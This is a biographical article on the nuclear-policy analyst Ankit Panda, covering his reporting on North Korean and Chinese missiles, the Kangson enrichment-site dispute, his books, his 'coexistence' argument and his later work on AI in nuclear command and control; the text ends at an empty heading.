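# Ankit Panda's career: from The Diplomat to nuclear policy and AI at the Carnegie Endowment

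## How did Ankit Panda come to write about nuclear weapons?

Ankit Panda, an American writer and analyst of nuclear weapons, came to the subject through journalism. For years he covered Asian security for The Diplomat, an online magazine on the Asia-Pacific, and made his name there by reporting on missiles and nuclear sites that governments had not disclosed. He is now Stanton Senior Fellow in the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington. His books include *Kim Jong Un and the Bomb* (2020) and *The New Nuclear Age* (2025). On his website he lists his subjects as nuclear strategy, escalation, nonproliferation, extended deterrence (one state's promise to defend another with its nuclear weapons) and the risks of new technologies such as artificial intelligence.

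Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation that the attacker would find unacceptable. The threat is credible only if some of the weapons would survive a first strike and somebody could still order their use. This is why analysts look at where a state keeps its missiles and at nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and networks through which leaders receive warning, decide and send orders to nuclear forces. Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have little incentive to strike first or to escalate in a crisis. It can easily break down when a government expects to lose its arsenal in a surprise attack, because that government has a reason to use its weapons early and a false alarm might be enough to make it launch them.

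Much of Panda's reporting relied on open-source analysis, which means drawing conclusions about weapons programmes from public material such as satellite images, state media and flight data. There is often little other evidence about North Korea. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, have had no access to the country since 2009, so even the agency works from satellite images and the photographs that Pyongyang chooses to publish. The method is limited because satellite images do not show what is inside buildings.

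### Princeton and The Diplomat

Panda studied public and international affairs at Princeton University and holds an AB (bachelor of arts). He graduated cum laude from the Woodrow Wilson School, the university's policy school, according to a 2022 biography, the Institute for Corean-American Studies' *Ankit Panda*. Neither that biography, his own site nor his official biography, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Ankit Panda*, gives his graduation year. His author page at the magazine, The Diplomat's *Ankit Panda*, also lists work at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, and at the Liechtenstein Institute on Self-Determination, a research centre at Princeton. These jobs are undated, so it is unclear whether he held either one before or during his time at The Diplomat.

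His start at the magazine has no public date either. He was probably working there by early 2014, because the *Asia Geopolitics* podcast, which he hosts, reached its tenth anniversary in February 2024. An old, undated biography at The Daily Beast describes him as a senior editor who wrote daily on security, geopolitics and economics and also had a column in the South China Morning Post. He was senior editor by January 2018, when the title appears under one of his articles. He also served as director of research for Diplomat Risk Intelligence, a political risk firm, according to a bookseller's author note, AbeBooks' *Ankit Panda*. He later became editor-at-large, again with no public date, and still holds that title. His output is unusually large, at roughly 3,000 pieces, based on an author page that runs to 255 screens with a dozen items on each.

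Much of that output is commentary on summits, elections and alliances, but the weapons stories contained facts that nobody had published. In December 2017, Panda reported in The Diplomat's *Introducing the DF-17* that China had twice flown a new missile carrying a hypersonic glide vehicle. Such a vehicle rides up on a ballistic missile, separates and glides towards its target at low altitude, so radars detect it later and defenders have less time to intercept it. In the first test, on 1 November, the payload flew about 1,400 kilometres from Inner Mongolia to a site in Xinjiang and landed within metres of its target. The second test came two weeks later.

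The account of the tests came from one anonymous US government source describing intelligence assessments, and readers had no picture of the glider to check it against. China first showed the DF-17 in public at a parade on 1 October 2019, according to the defence publisher Janes. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Dong Feng-17* notes that the US Defense Department dates the first deployments to 2020, about when the assessments in Panda's story had expected the missile to be ready. The parade could not confirm the accuracy figure in the story.

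For a story in The Diplomat on 3 January 2018, Panda had evidence besides the private tip. He and Dave Schmerler, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in California, reported that a North Korean missile had crashed in a North Korean town. A US government source had told the magazine that a Hwasong-12, an intermediate-range missile, lost its first-stage engines about a minute into a test on 28 April 2017 and came down in Tokchon, a small city 39 kilometres from the launch site.

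Panda and Schmerler then checked Google Earth and found disturbed ground where a building had stood, and a damaged greenhouse next to it. Frequent images from Planet Labs, a commercial satellite company, showed that the change happened between 26 and 29 April. To find the launch site, they matched a picture of Kim Jong Un from a slideshow at a state concert that July to the entrance of an underground hangar at Pukchang Airfield. They could not establish whether anyone had died.

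By the time of the article, North Korea had twice fired missiles over Japan without formal warning, and Panda and Schmerler pointed out that a missile failing at the wrong moment on that path could look like an attack. They also worried about the hangar. If North Korea kept its missiles in tunnels, and could perhaps fuel them there, American planners could not count on finding them at known launch pads. That made a disarming first strike close to impossible, because enough of the arsenal would survive for North Korea to retaliate.

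### The Kangson dispute

A state making a uranium bomb has to enrich the uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope uranium-235 from under one per cent to around 90 per cent. Gas centrifuges linked in cascades do this. North Korea had shown an American delegation one centrifuge plant, at its Yongbyon nuclear complex, in 2010, and specialists had long expected there were others. In May 2018 the Washington Post, citing David Albright of the Institute for Science and International Security, reported a hidden site "believed to be called Kangsong". Within weeks journalists had learned that US intelligence called it Kangson.

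That was enough to start a search. Kangson is the colonial-era name of Chollima, a steel town just outside Pyongyang. Jeffrey Lewis, who led a team of open-source researchers at the Middlebury centre, eliminated large facilities in the area until he had a candidate. According to the Middlebury Institute, Panda confirmed with US intelligence sources on 13 July that Lewis's building was the one they meant.

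In a 2018 article in The Diplomat, Panda stated flatly that the site was North Korea's first covert enrichment plant and had been enriching uranium for weapons for more than a decade, possibly for fifteen years. The public evidence was circumstantial. A kilometre-long wall ringed the site, enclosing blocks of flats that might house scientists. There was a monument of the sort that often commemorates a visit by the leader, yet state media had never shown such a visit. In eight winter images from 2017 and 2018, the roof of the main hall was bare while neighbouring roofs were covered in snow, so something inside was giving off heat. An image from April 2002 showed the hall under construction, around the time North Korea was turning seriously to centrifuges.

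None of this distinguishes an enrichment plant from another busy military factory. Lewis acknowledged in the article that his team could not say whether the building was an enrichment plant, only that it was suitable for one and that nothing obvious counted against it. The evidence pointed to a sensitive site, but readers had to rely on Panda's anonymous sources for the claim that it was an enrichment plant.

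Much depended on whether they were right. One of them said that a 2017 estimate by the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which held that North Korea had material for at least 60 weapons and was producing enough for 12 more each year, assumed production at Kangson as well as Yongbyon. If Kangson produced none, the estimate was presumably too high. Estimates of Kangson's output also differed, from about 20 per cent above Yongbyon's, based on floor area, to double Yongbyon's, according to a US intelligence source.

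Washington and Pyongyang were also negotiating, and a freeze at Yongbyon alone would have left a second plant running. Verification, which means checking by inspection or technical means that a party is keeping to an agreed limit, would have had to begin with North Korea declaring sites it had hidden. Panda thought publicity might make North Korea less inclined to hide the second plant.

Within weeks, in August 2018, 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea, published a rebuttal. *Much Ado About Kangson* argued that fences, workers' housing and Kim monuments are ordinary features of North Korean factories. It also argued that the location made little sense, because the site was 1.4 kilometres from the highway between Pyongyang and the port of Nampo and had no checkpoint on its access road, while a missile factory two miles away had several layers of security. It added that the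 army brigades that build nuclear facilities would have left traces in satellite images. It guessed that the site was an extension of the missile factory but conceded that there was no definitive proof. A footnote criticised Panda's sourcing on the grounds that intelligence officials pass on estimates and that agencies often disagree.

Albright was also cautious. He explained in an October 2018 paper for the Institute for Science and International Security that he had chosen to describe the uncertainties among governments without revealing, or even knowing, the site's exact location.

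*New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020), published by 38 North in December, made a more technical case against the enrichment claim and included an annex by Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA. The hall was big enough for 5,000 to 6,000 centrifuges, but its windows suggested an upper floor. An engineer would be unlikely to put centrifuges upstairs, because they stand on concrete pads weighing several hundred kilograms, or under a heavy ceiling, because of the risk of earthquakes. The site also lacked the air-conditioning units visible at Yongbyon. A plant of this size should move 40 to 60 cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin, in and out each year, but according to a UN panel, the governments watching the site had noticed none. The site seemed more likely to be a workshop making centrifuge parts.

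Reuters asked several people whether Kangson was enriching uranium, in a story that Business Recorder ran as *Mysterious N.Korea site may be building nuclear components, report says*. Albright still saw anomalies that ruled out high confidence. A source familiar with US intelligence saw reasons to believe that the site was enriching uranium but called the evidence inconclusive, a much weaker claim than Panda had published in 2018. Panda said Kangson had many of the features of an enrichment site.

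The balance shifted in September 2024, when North Korean state media published photographs of Kim inspecting centrifuges at an unnamed plant. The Middlebury researchers, working with the specialist news service NK Pro, matched the photographs to Kangson in *North Korea appears to confirm existence of second uranium enrichment plant* (2024). Weeks earlier, the IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024) had noted only that the complex resembled the Yongbyon plant and had a new annex. That November, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, judged the photographs consistent with the main building and the annex in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, and referred to an "undeclared enrichment facility at Kangson".

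The agency has since become firmer about Kangson. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* quotes Grossi referring in June 2026 to the "ongoing operation" of enrichment there. An IAEA report of 28 August 2026 found signs that the annex had started operating in January, according to a Reuters story published by Egypt Independent, *North Korea has built a new uranium enrichment facility* (2026). The same report weakens one of the objections from 2020, because it describes a new building at Yongbyon where North Korea appears to have installed cascades on both floors. By November 2026, the news agency AFP was routinely naming Kangson alongside Yongbyon and a third site, Kusong, in The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026).

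So Panda and Lewis identified the right building, but it is less certain that Panda got its history right. No inspector has been inside, and photographs from 2024 cannot show what was in the hall in 2003 or 2018. Much of the evidence on both sides would fit a workshop for centrifuge parts that later housed cascades.

### The Federation of American Scientists

By the time of the Kangson story, Panda was also an adjunct senior fellow at the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank that veterans of the Manhattan Project founded in 1945. The note under that article lists the fellowship, but the note under the Tokchon article, six months earlier, gives only his title at the magazine. The fellowship therefore probably began in the first half of 2018, though his biographies do not date it. He held it alongside the senior editorship, according to his publisher's biography, Hurst's *Ankit Panda*.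 He worked in the Defense Posture Project, which Adam Mount directed. His work there covered nuclear and conventional forces in Asia, deterrence and nuclear strategy, according to AbeBooks' copy of his biography.

The main group project of those years was a report on what to do about a North Korea that keeps its nuclear weapons. Mount and Andrea Berger, a researcher at the Middlebury centre, assembled a group from the United States, South Korea, Japan, Canada and Britain, which included Panda and met three times in the spring and summer of 2018. Their *Report of the International Study Group on North Korea Policy* (2019) started from the premise that no mix of economic, diplomatic or military pressure could verifiably eliminate the arsenal on acceptable terms within a few years. Mount and Berger cited a 2018 article by Panda, among other writings, to support this view. They also doubted that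 inspectors could ever certify complete disarmament, even with unrestricted access. That doubt is easy to understand given the argument over Kangson, a single building beside a highway.

The group's first recommendation was a "threshold agreement" that would set a minimum of stability by stopping the unlimited growth of North Korea's arsenal and the sale of weapons or know-how to other countries. Arms control and confidence-building measures would follow. If the agreement held, the United States and its partners would vet foreign investment projects in North Korea case by case and lift some sanctions in return for specific steps. Humanitarian aid would be kept separate from the negotiations. The group also wanted Washington and Pyongyang to open permanent interest sections, offices that do part of an embassy's work, in each other's capitals.

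The group still sought disarmament, but over decades, and insisted that nobody should ever accept North Korea as a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That position is awkward, since it means planning for an arsenal while refusing to recognise it. The group argued that pursuing only quick disarmament had made matters worse by giving Pyongyang reasons to expand and conceal its weapons. Another member, Sokeel Park of the refugee-support group Liberty in North Korea, told UPI (2019) that the report called for a change of mindset as well as of policy. Members endorsed the general approach but not necessarily every provision, so Panda may not have agreed with each recommendation. He helped present the results with Mount and Mira Rapp-Hooper in New York on 28 March 2019, at an event announced in The Korea Society's *Federation of American Scientists International Study Group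 on North Korea Policy Briefing* (2019).

His author page at The Diplomat lists several other fellowships and programmes for younger specialists, without dates. They include the Korea Society's Kim Koo fellowship and the Young Leader programme of the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual security conference in Singapore. His time at the Federation has no published end date either, but it ended before he moved to Carnegie. He was already a senior fellow there when Reuters asked him about Kangson in December 2020.

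## What did his book on North Korea argue, and what has he done at Carnegie?

Panda published *Kim Jong Un and the Bomb* in June 2020, while he was still at The Diplomat and the Federation of American Scientists. He argues that Kim sees nuclear weapons as the key to his regime's survival and will not give them up, so the United States has to reduce the danger of a nuclear war with North Korea instead of waiting for it to disarm. As in his journalism, he worked from intelligence assessments and interviews with officials.

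### Why Kim wanted the bomb

Kim Jong Un inherited North Korea's nuclear programme. The country built its first reactor in 1963, under his grandfather Kim Il Sung, according to the Kirkus review of *Kim Jong Un and the Bomb*. At a Chatham House webinar in mid-2020, Panda traced the family's thinking to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, from which Kim Il Sung concluded that a small state could not count on a great power to protect it. He responded with *byungjin*, the pursuit of a strong defence and a prosperous economy at the same time. Kim Jong Un revived the slogan in 2013, a little over a year after his father's death, and made nuclear weapons central to the defence policy.

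Kim also had the more recent examples of Saddam Hussein of Iraq and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, who both fell from power without nuclear weapons. Panda thinks Kim concluded that he needed nuclear weapons to avoid the same fate, according to a review of *Kim Jong Un and the Bomb* in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper.

Having nuclear weapons does not by itself deter a much stronger enemy. North Korea would lose a long conventional war, and if it waited, as Iraq did, while the United States assembled an invasion force, it might lose its missiles as well. Panda therefore expects Kim to threaten nuclear use early, before any attack has begun. *Two Hands Are Better Than One*, a 2020 review in 38 North, quotes a passage in which Panda imagines Kim's reasoning in a crisis. Kim fears that stealth aircraft will destroy his missiles, or that cyberattacks and jamming will cut him off from them, so he puts warheads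 on his shorter-range missiles and picks targets. These include an American air base on Guam, the US headquarters at Yokosuka in Japan and a missile-defence battery in South Korea. He holds back his intercontinental ballistic missiles so that the threat to American cities gives the president a reason not to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Panda thinks only a "total crisis" would bring Kim to this point.

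The plan depends on Washington believing in the ICBMs, so Panda gives much weight to 2017. On 4 July that year, North Korea flight-tested an ICBM for the first time. At Chatham House, he compared the moment to 1971, when China first tested one. Until the 2017 test, American policymakers were used to threatening North Korea with nuclear weapons without facing the same threat at home. In November, after testing a larger missile, the Hwasong-15, Kim declared his deterrent complete.

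North Korea's ICBMs were technically unproven. Kim had tested them only three times, and specialists doubted whether his re-entry vehicle, the shell that protects a warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere, would survive. Panda argues that deterrence also works through fear. Senior American officers testified in 2017 that they took the missiles seriously, and Kim had calculated that being taken seriously was enough.

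The same missiles unsettled America's allies. If the United States might lose New York by defending Seoul, South Koreans and Japanese could reasonably wonder whether it would do so. Charles de Gaulle had the same worry about American protection of France in the 1960s. Strategists call the problem decoupling, and Panda feared it would gradually push both allies towards nuclear weapons of their own.

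He also used the tests to explain why Kim turned to diplomacy in 2018. He told the Chatham House audience that sanctions had stayed roughly constant while North Korea's capabilities had changed, so Kim negotiated because he could now bargain from strength. The claim about sanctions is doubtful. The UN Security Council tightened them several times in 2016 and 2017, and Panda pointed out that Kim's offer at the Hanoi summit in February 2019 was aimed at getting them lifted.

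### Who controls the weapons

Panda devotes a chapter to command and control, which a library's record of the book lists as "Fear, command, control". He starts from what the political scientist Peter Feaver called the always/never dilemma. Nuclear weapons must always work when the leader orders their use and must never go off without that order. Measures that help meet one requirement tend to make the other harder to meet.

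Kim could keep every launch decision to himself, which protects him against a rash or disloyal officer. But then an enemy who killed him or cut his communications might disable the whole arsenal. He could instead give commanders launch authority in advance (pre-delegation) or arrange for it to pass to a successor if he died (devolution). Or he could make the system "fail-deadly", so that the people handling the weapons already know to fire if deterrence breaks down. Dawn's reviewer reads Panda as considering the fail-deadly arrangement likely.

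Panda had already worked on the question in a 2017 article for War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence, written with the political scientist Vipin Narang. They compared North Korea with Pakistan, which is believed to keep its weapons under central control in peacetime but might loosen that control when it disperses them in a crisis. They judged that North Korea faced even greater pressures.

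A war could start by mistake because a fail-deadly system has to act on bad information. An officer who loses contact with Pyongyang may not be able to tell a technical fault from the death of Kim, and his country's strategy is to shoot first. Panda sets out several scenarios of accidental or unauthorised use. In an interview with his own magazine, The Diplomat (*Ankit Panda on Kim Jong Un and the Bomb*, 2020), he acknowledged that command and control is a significant blind spot even for US intelligence, which can much more easily watch reactors and missile factories. This part of the book is therefore mostly theory and comparison with other nuclear states. In *Can North Korea Control Its Nuclear Weapons?* (2020), a Wall Street Journal article, he drew the unusual conclusion that avoiding an accidental disaster depends partly on Kim improving his control over the arsenal.

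### The reception

Reviewers mostly liked the book. The critic for NK News predicted in *Nuclear map of 'Kim Jong Un and the Bomb'* that it would hold up over time, and Foreign Affairs called it "deeply informed". The reviewer for 38 North was much harsher. He thought Panda covered missiles well but diplomacy poorly, and accused him of leaving out anything that did not fit the claim that the Kims had always been determined to have the bomb.

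The book left out several periods when North Korea limited its nuclear and missile programs. North Korea stopped reprocessing plutonium in 1991, before it had any nuclear weapons, and did not resume until 2003. In 1994 it agreed to shut a working reactor and scrap two larger ones in exchange for reactors less suited to making bombs, which it could not have run without American cooperation. It disabled facilities at Yongbyon again in 2008. In 2018 Kim halted nuclear and long-range missile tests before he had a proven ICBM. The reviewer thought this record was consistent with a government that wanted an end to American hostility, partly to reduce its dependence on China, and would make concessions to get it.

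He also found Panda's policy incoherent. Panda proposed to cap the arsenal, then reduce it and eventually eliminate it, starting with the production of nuclear material and warheads and moving on to missiles. Yet he gave elimination "a vanishingly small probability". And he offered Kim little beyond sanctions relief, although Pyongyang had long asked for smaller military exercises, a formal end to the Korean War and diplomatic relations.

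Later events have supported Panda's forecast more than his account of the history. In September 2022 North Korea declared that it would never give up its weapons, and it has not changed its position since. But a government that had hoped for a deal and given up on one after the Hanoi summit would have done the same, so the declaration does not settle what Kim or his father wanted earlier.

### The move to Carnegie

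Panda joined Carnegie within about three months of the book's publication. The Diplomat's July 2020 interview lists his previous posts, while 38 North's September review calls him Stanton Senior Fellow. His Carnegie Endowment biography does not date the appointment. The title presumably refers to the Stanton Foundation, founded by the broadcasting executive Frank Stanton, which funds nuclear security fellowships at several American institutions.

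Carnegie's nuclear programme aims to reduce the risk of nuclear war and expects its experts to propose ways to do so, whereas a journalist can stop at finding out what is happening. The audience is also different. US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, has sought Panda's analysis, as have Space Command and Indo-Pacific Command, and he has consulted for the United Nations. He has testified on South Korea and Japan before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, and has appeared before the Senate Subcommittee on Strategic Forces. The biography doesn't date either hearing.

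In an early project, Panda addressed a gap in his own proposal to cap North Korea's arsenal, since a cap is worth little if nobody can check it. He co-edited *New Approaches to Verifying and Monitoring North Korea's Nuclear Arsenal* (2021), which examines how to check it. At Chatham House the year before, he had described the kind of bargain he had in mind. The United States would lift sanctions on North Korean textiles for a fixed period, and in return North Korea would open facilities at Yongbyon. He estimated that these made up about 40 per cent of the country's capacity to make nuclear material. He chose textiles because the trade is fairly innocuous, whereas much of the revenue from seafood goes to the navy. Such a deal would leave most of the programme running, but it would let each side find out whether the other kept its word.

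In *Indo-Pacific Missile Arsenals* (2023), he turned to the wider region. In an article that November, according to Carnegie's summary, he argued that long-range missiles may look like an advantage to each country that buys them but make all of them less safe. The two Koreas are his clearest example. South Korea plans to strike the North's missiles before they are launched, which gives the North a reason to fire them sooner. In March 2024 he warned that a crisis between the two could quickly become a large war.

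*The New Nuclear Age* (2025) is about the great powers. Panda argues that the relatively quiet decades after the Cold War are over, because the United States now has two major nuclear rivals, Russia and China, and the treaties that once limited arsenals have ended. He also discusses new technologies, including artificial intelligence. He takes much the same view of nuclear danger as in his book on North Korea, that governments will keep these weapons for a long time and the urgent task is to stop a crisis from escalating out of control.

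### Coexistence or denuclearisation

Panda used the word "coexistence" for North Korea in 2020, and made the full case for it in 2025 with Frank Aum, a fellow specialist on the country. In *Pursuing Stable Coexistence*, Aum and Panda (2025) proposed that Washington maintain deterrence but treat denuclearisation as a distant aspiration, and aim in the meantime for largely normal relations, with low military hostility and regular contact.

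Aum and Panda wanted the United States to move first, because the stronger side would risk less if it got nothing back. It could declare the Korean War over, stop sending bombers and aircraft carriers to the peninsula, and propose a summit. 38 North's reviewer had accused Panda of overlooking similar inducements. Aum and Panda also explained the 2018 summits differently from how Panda had in his Chatham House talk. They pointed out that North Korea had repeatedly offered talks between 2012 and 2017, and that the summits came about because Donald Trump accepted.

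Much of their evidence is historical. In 2005 the United States sanctioned a Macau bank, effectively freezing $25 million of North Korean money. North Korea then left multilateral talks for a year and carried out its first nuclear test. The pressure campaign of 2012 to 2017 coincided with four more nuclear tests and nearly 100 missile tests. Between 1994 and 2002, when the two governments were talking, North Korea tested one ballistic missile and reprocessed no plutonium.

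The pattern is real, but it does not show that talks caused the restraint, since North Korea may be more willing to talk when it has no tests planned. Missile tests are also an incomplete measure of restraint. North Korea was turning to uranium enrichment, the programme behind Kangson, towards the end of that quiet period, and Panda remarked in 2020 that its centrifuges had kept spinning during the pause in long-range tests after 2017.

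The language of the debate soon moved closer to Panda's position. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, called for "peaceful coexistence" in his inaugural address in June 2025, and in September Kim said he was open to it with the United States but not with Seoul, as Panda recounted in an article for the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Kim's condition was that Washington abandon its "absurd pursuit" of denuclearisation. American strategy documents released in 2026 do not use the word "denuclearisation", according to Brookings' *Rethinking North Korea diplomacy*, which cautions that the omission may be more a signal to Kim than a change of policy.

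In August 2026 Trump announced that he had ordered the Pentagon to cut joint exercises with South Korea substantially. He cited his good relationship with Kim and complained that Seoul had refused to help in the American war against Iran. Five days later, on 21 August, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published Panda's article "Trump Wants Kim Back at the Table. He Must Focus on Coexistence, Not Denuclearization". As quoted in The Korea Times' *S. Korea, US must address drill cuts for 'productive' engagement with Kim* (2026), Panda argued that American military campaigns to remove the leaders of Iran and Venezuela had tied Kim's survival more closely to his weapons. He said Washington and its allies could keep denuclearisation as a long-term objective "in private".

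Panda criticized Trump's order, although he and Aum had themselves recommended cutting back some displays of force. He objected that the president had acted on impulse and punished an ally in the process. Lee also wanted to engage Pyongyang, and might have backed a summit if Trump had not started what Panda called an "unnecessary crisis". In October, Panda put the chance of a Trump-Kim meeting at the next month's Asia-Pacific summit in China below 10 per cent, according to The Korea Times' *Trump-Kim summit unlikely in near future amid N. Korean demands* (2026). Panda's *What Kim Jong Un’s latest nuclear tour signals about his stance* (2026) suggested that Kim's tour of his warhead facilities in late November might hint at the sort of arms control talks he would accept.

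Those who want to keep denuclearisation as the goal dispute the premise that Kim will never trade away his nuclear weapons. In 2018, Kim affirmed a "firm and unwavering commitment to complete denuclearization" while Trump promised security guarantees. The Geopolitics' *Kim Jong Un’s Next Deal Should Be With Trump* treats this as a sign that the weapons are still negotiable. But that was before the 2022 declaration, and North Korea has since said it will not attend talks with its arsenal on the agenda.

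A more serious objection comes from South Korea. *Trump-Kim deal at South Korea's expense?*, a 2026 column in The Korea Times, warns that Washington may come to treat the arsenal as something to manage, which is much easier to tolerate in the United States than in Seoul. The worst case is a deal that removes only the ICBMs, which would make Americans safe but leave in place every missile that can reach Seoul or Tokyo. Panda raised this danger in 2020. Andrew Yeo of Brookings told the Lawfare podcast that the big concern was Trump and Kim negotiating a deal without the South Koreans.

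A cap also needs an agreed starting number, and estimates differ. Trump has cited 57 weapons, while Seoul estimates between 80 and 120. Croucher (2026) reports in *Why Trump Should Go Nuclear With North Korea’s Little Rocket Man* that the Stockholm research institute SIPRI estimates around 60, with material for at least 30 more. If the true total is near the highest estimate, North Korea could sign a cap and hide dozens of warheads.

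Some officials also worry about precedent, because North Korea is the only state to have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, left it and built nuclear weapons, and accepting the result might encourage others. Panda replies that the world has already tacitly accepted North Korea's weapons, as it has those of India, Israel and Pakistan, and that acknowledging them confers no legal status. Moon Chung-in, a South Korean foreign policy scholar, holds a similar position. In an interview with Bahk (2026), *Denuclearization can no longer be on agenda for US-NK talks*, he put suspension and reduction first, with elimination as a possible later stage.

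Panda's critics could press harder on one weakness in his formula. Kim wants the United States to give up the goal of denuclearisation, and Washington can't easily keep that goal private when Panda has recommended doing so in a published article. If Washington renounces it convincingly enough to satisfy Kim, it may also convince South Koreans that they need their own bomb. Aum and Panda expect the opposite, because surveys showed South Korean support for a bomb falling when tensions eased in 2018. But the United States was still officially seeking denuclearisation then, so those surveys cannot show how South Koreans would react if it stopped.

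## When and how did AI enter his work?

By 2025, Panda was treating artificial intelligence as a nuclear issue. *The New Nuclear Age* covers it among other new technologies, and he devoted an episode of his podcast to it that April. By September 2026, he was calling AI and nuclear weapons "a major focus of my research" in his newsletter post *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (2026). By his own recollection, his personal interest in computing and language is much older.

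### What he remembers

Panda described his history with AI in *One Nuclear Policy Thinker's Approach to AI Use*, an essay he published on 6 December 2026. That history began at Princeton, where he minored in translation studies and came across WordNet, a university project that grouped English words by synonym and recorded how the groups were related. He wanted to know whether computers could use maps of meaning like this to translate between languages. WordNet belongs to an older kind of AI research in which people compiled entries by hand, whereas today's language models learn how words relate from enormous amounts of text. He was also interested, to a lesser degree, in computer vision, and had engineer friends who followed early work on self-driving vehicles.

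In the early 2010s, Panda taught himself to code in Python and JavaScript. The most complex thing he remembers building was a version of PageRank, the algorithm Google first used to rank web pages by the links pointing to them. His degree is in public and international affairs, and he describes himself as "not a technical person by training".

He followed machine learning from the outside for much of the decade. He remembers OpenAI releasing GPT-2, an early language model, in November 2019, and chuckling at a Reddit forum where bots built on the model talked to each other. He drifted away from the subject during the pandemic and returned in November 2022, when he used ChatGPT on the day it came out. For the next three years he found such models fun but not much use for his work. He says that changed when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and he has used AI far more heavily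 since.

There is no particular reason to doubt Panda's account, since he claims no early foresight and admits that he lost interest for a few years. But he was writing more than a decade after some of the events, and his curiosity about machine translation as a student does not explain why he took up AI as a research subject after specializing in North Korean missiles. The dated record is more helpful on that question.

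### What the record shows

Every two weeks, Panda hosts *Thinking the Unthinkable*, a podcast on nuclear weapons, for War on the Rocks. On 9 April 2025, in *The Intersection Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, he interviewed Edward Geist, a RAND Corporation researcher who had written a book on AI and nuclear warfare. They discussed the limits of what computers can do and how hard it is to adapt AI to an enemy who uses deception. AI might pick out hidden missiles from masses of sensor data, leaving fewer to survive a first strike, but decoys might fool it.

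The interview took place seven months before Opus 4.5 came out, so Panda was studying AI professionally while he still found it of little use in his own work. Most of his dated work on AI comes after November 2025, so using the new models may have strengthened his interest. The timing may also be a coincidence, since several organisations were starting projects on AI and nuclear weapons at about the same time and wanted nuclear specialists for them.

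His official biographies changed later still. In February 2026 the Carnegie Endowment listed his research interests as nuclear strategy, escalation, missiles and missile defence, space security and American alliances. By August it had added "artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons" in second place, after nuclear strategy, and removed missiles. By September Panda was describing his work more broadly on his own website, as covering the risks that AI and other emerging technologies pose "to human safety and geopolitics".

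These pages don't reliably show when he took up the subject, because institutions are slow to update them. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, names him as chair of a working group on AI, yet its biography of him still has the older list of interests, which omits AI. MIT's biography has the same list. Panda is an affiliate of the university's Center for Nuclear Security Policy. The appointment is probably recent, since it appears in Carnegie's August biography but not in the February one.

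Panda joined a project at the Institute for Security and Technology, which has worked on AI and national security since 2017. The institute hosted a discussion on modernising nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) in 2019, and later proposed ways for governments to reduce the risks of putting AI into these systems. The current initiative, supported by the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, examines how nuclear-armed states might build advanced AI into NC3 and whether this would make deterrence more or less stable, according to the institute's *AI and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*.

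In December 2025 the institute announced a second phase with four working groups, in *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025). One would study competition over AI, and the others would cover views from different countries, the technology's likely development, and norms and governance. Panda chairs the first, the AI-NC3 Competitive Dynamics Working Group. The institute introduced the groups' leaders on 1 June 2026 in *Meet the Executive Committee Members, Working Group Co-Chairs, and Working Group Experts* (2026), three weeks after a plenary session in Washington. Panda presumably became chair between the two announcements.

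Competition is a natural subject for Panda after his work on Asian missile arsenals. AI in command systems could drive competition as those missiles have, if each government adopts it out of fear that a rival will otherwise make decisions faster.

### The February 2026 roundtable

On 10 February 2026, more than 60 people from government, industry, universities, think tanks and philanthropy met in Washington to discuss AI and nuclear risk. The Federation of American Scientists, where Panda had been a fellow before joining Carnegie, organised the meeting with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and helped pay for the event. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, and Representative Don Bacon, a Republican, gave congressional perspectives.

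New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, had expired five days before the meeting. The United States also planned to spend nearly $1 trillion over a decade on operating and modernising its nuclear forces. New networks for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) were a major part of that work, and there were proposals to include commercial systems in them.

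The organisers commissioned two short papers for participants to read in advance. Panda wrote one, on what people working on AI could and could not learn from the nuclear age, and Austin Long of MIT's Center for Nuclear Security Policy wrote the other. A note on the author listed the connection between nuclear weapons systems and AI as one of Panda's current research interests, at about the time when Carnegie's biography still omitted it.

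*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in March 2026, reports that participants found the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons useful but incomplete. Governments built the bomb and kept control of it, whereas private companies are developing AI, mostly for commercial customers. Companies are also putting more than $400 billion into data centres for AI, compared with the less than $50 billion spent on the Manhattan Project.

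They also thought it unhelpful to be simply for or against AI in nuclear forces, because parts of NC3 already use it. They sorted the possible uses into eight kinds and saw large differences in risk between them. Using AI in weapons research might be less risky than using it to advise a leader on whether to launch, which could be extremely dangerous. Much of the appeal of military AI is that it speeds up decisions, but one panellist pointed out that delay can be valuable in a nuclear crisis, since slow human channels leave time for diplomacy and restraint.

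Participants also said that policymakers often don't understand current models well enough to write precise rules for them, while developers know little about how nuclear forces operate or how leaders decide in a crisis. Testing is also hard, because a model may be very good at one task and unexpectedly bad at another. Panda is well suited to such a meeting because he is a nuclear analyst who experiments with language models in his spare time.

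The Federation then drew up a list of policy options. It proposed that AI never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons, that any AI in nuclear systems go through specially designed tests, and that governments begin with lower-risk jobs such as maintenance and support for verification. Participants did not have to endorse the list, so it is not evidence of Panda's own position. The participants also did not agree on whether AI would make nuclear weapons safer or more dangerous overall.

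### The newsletter and the podcast

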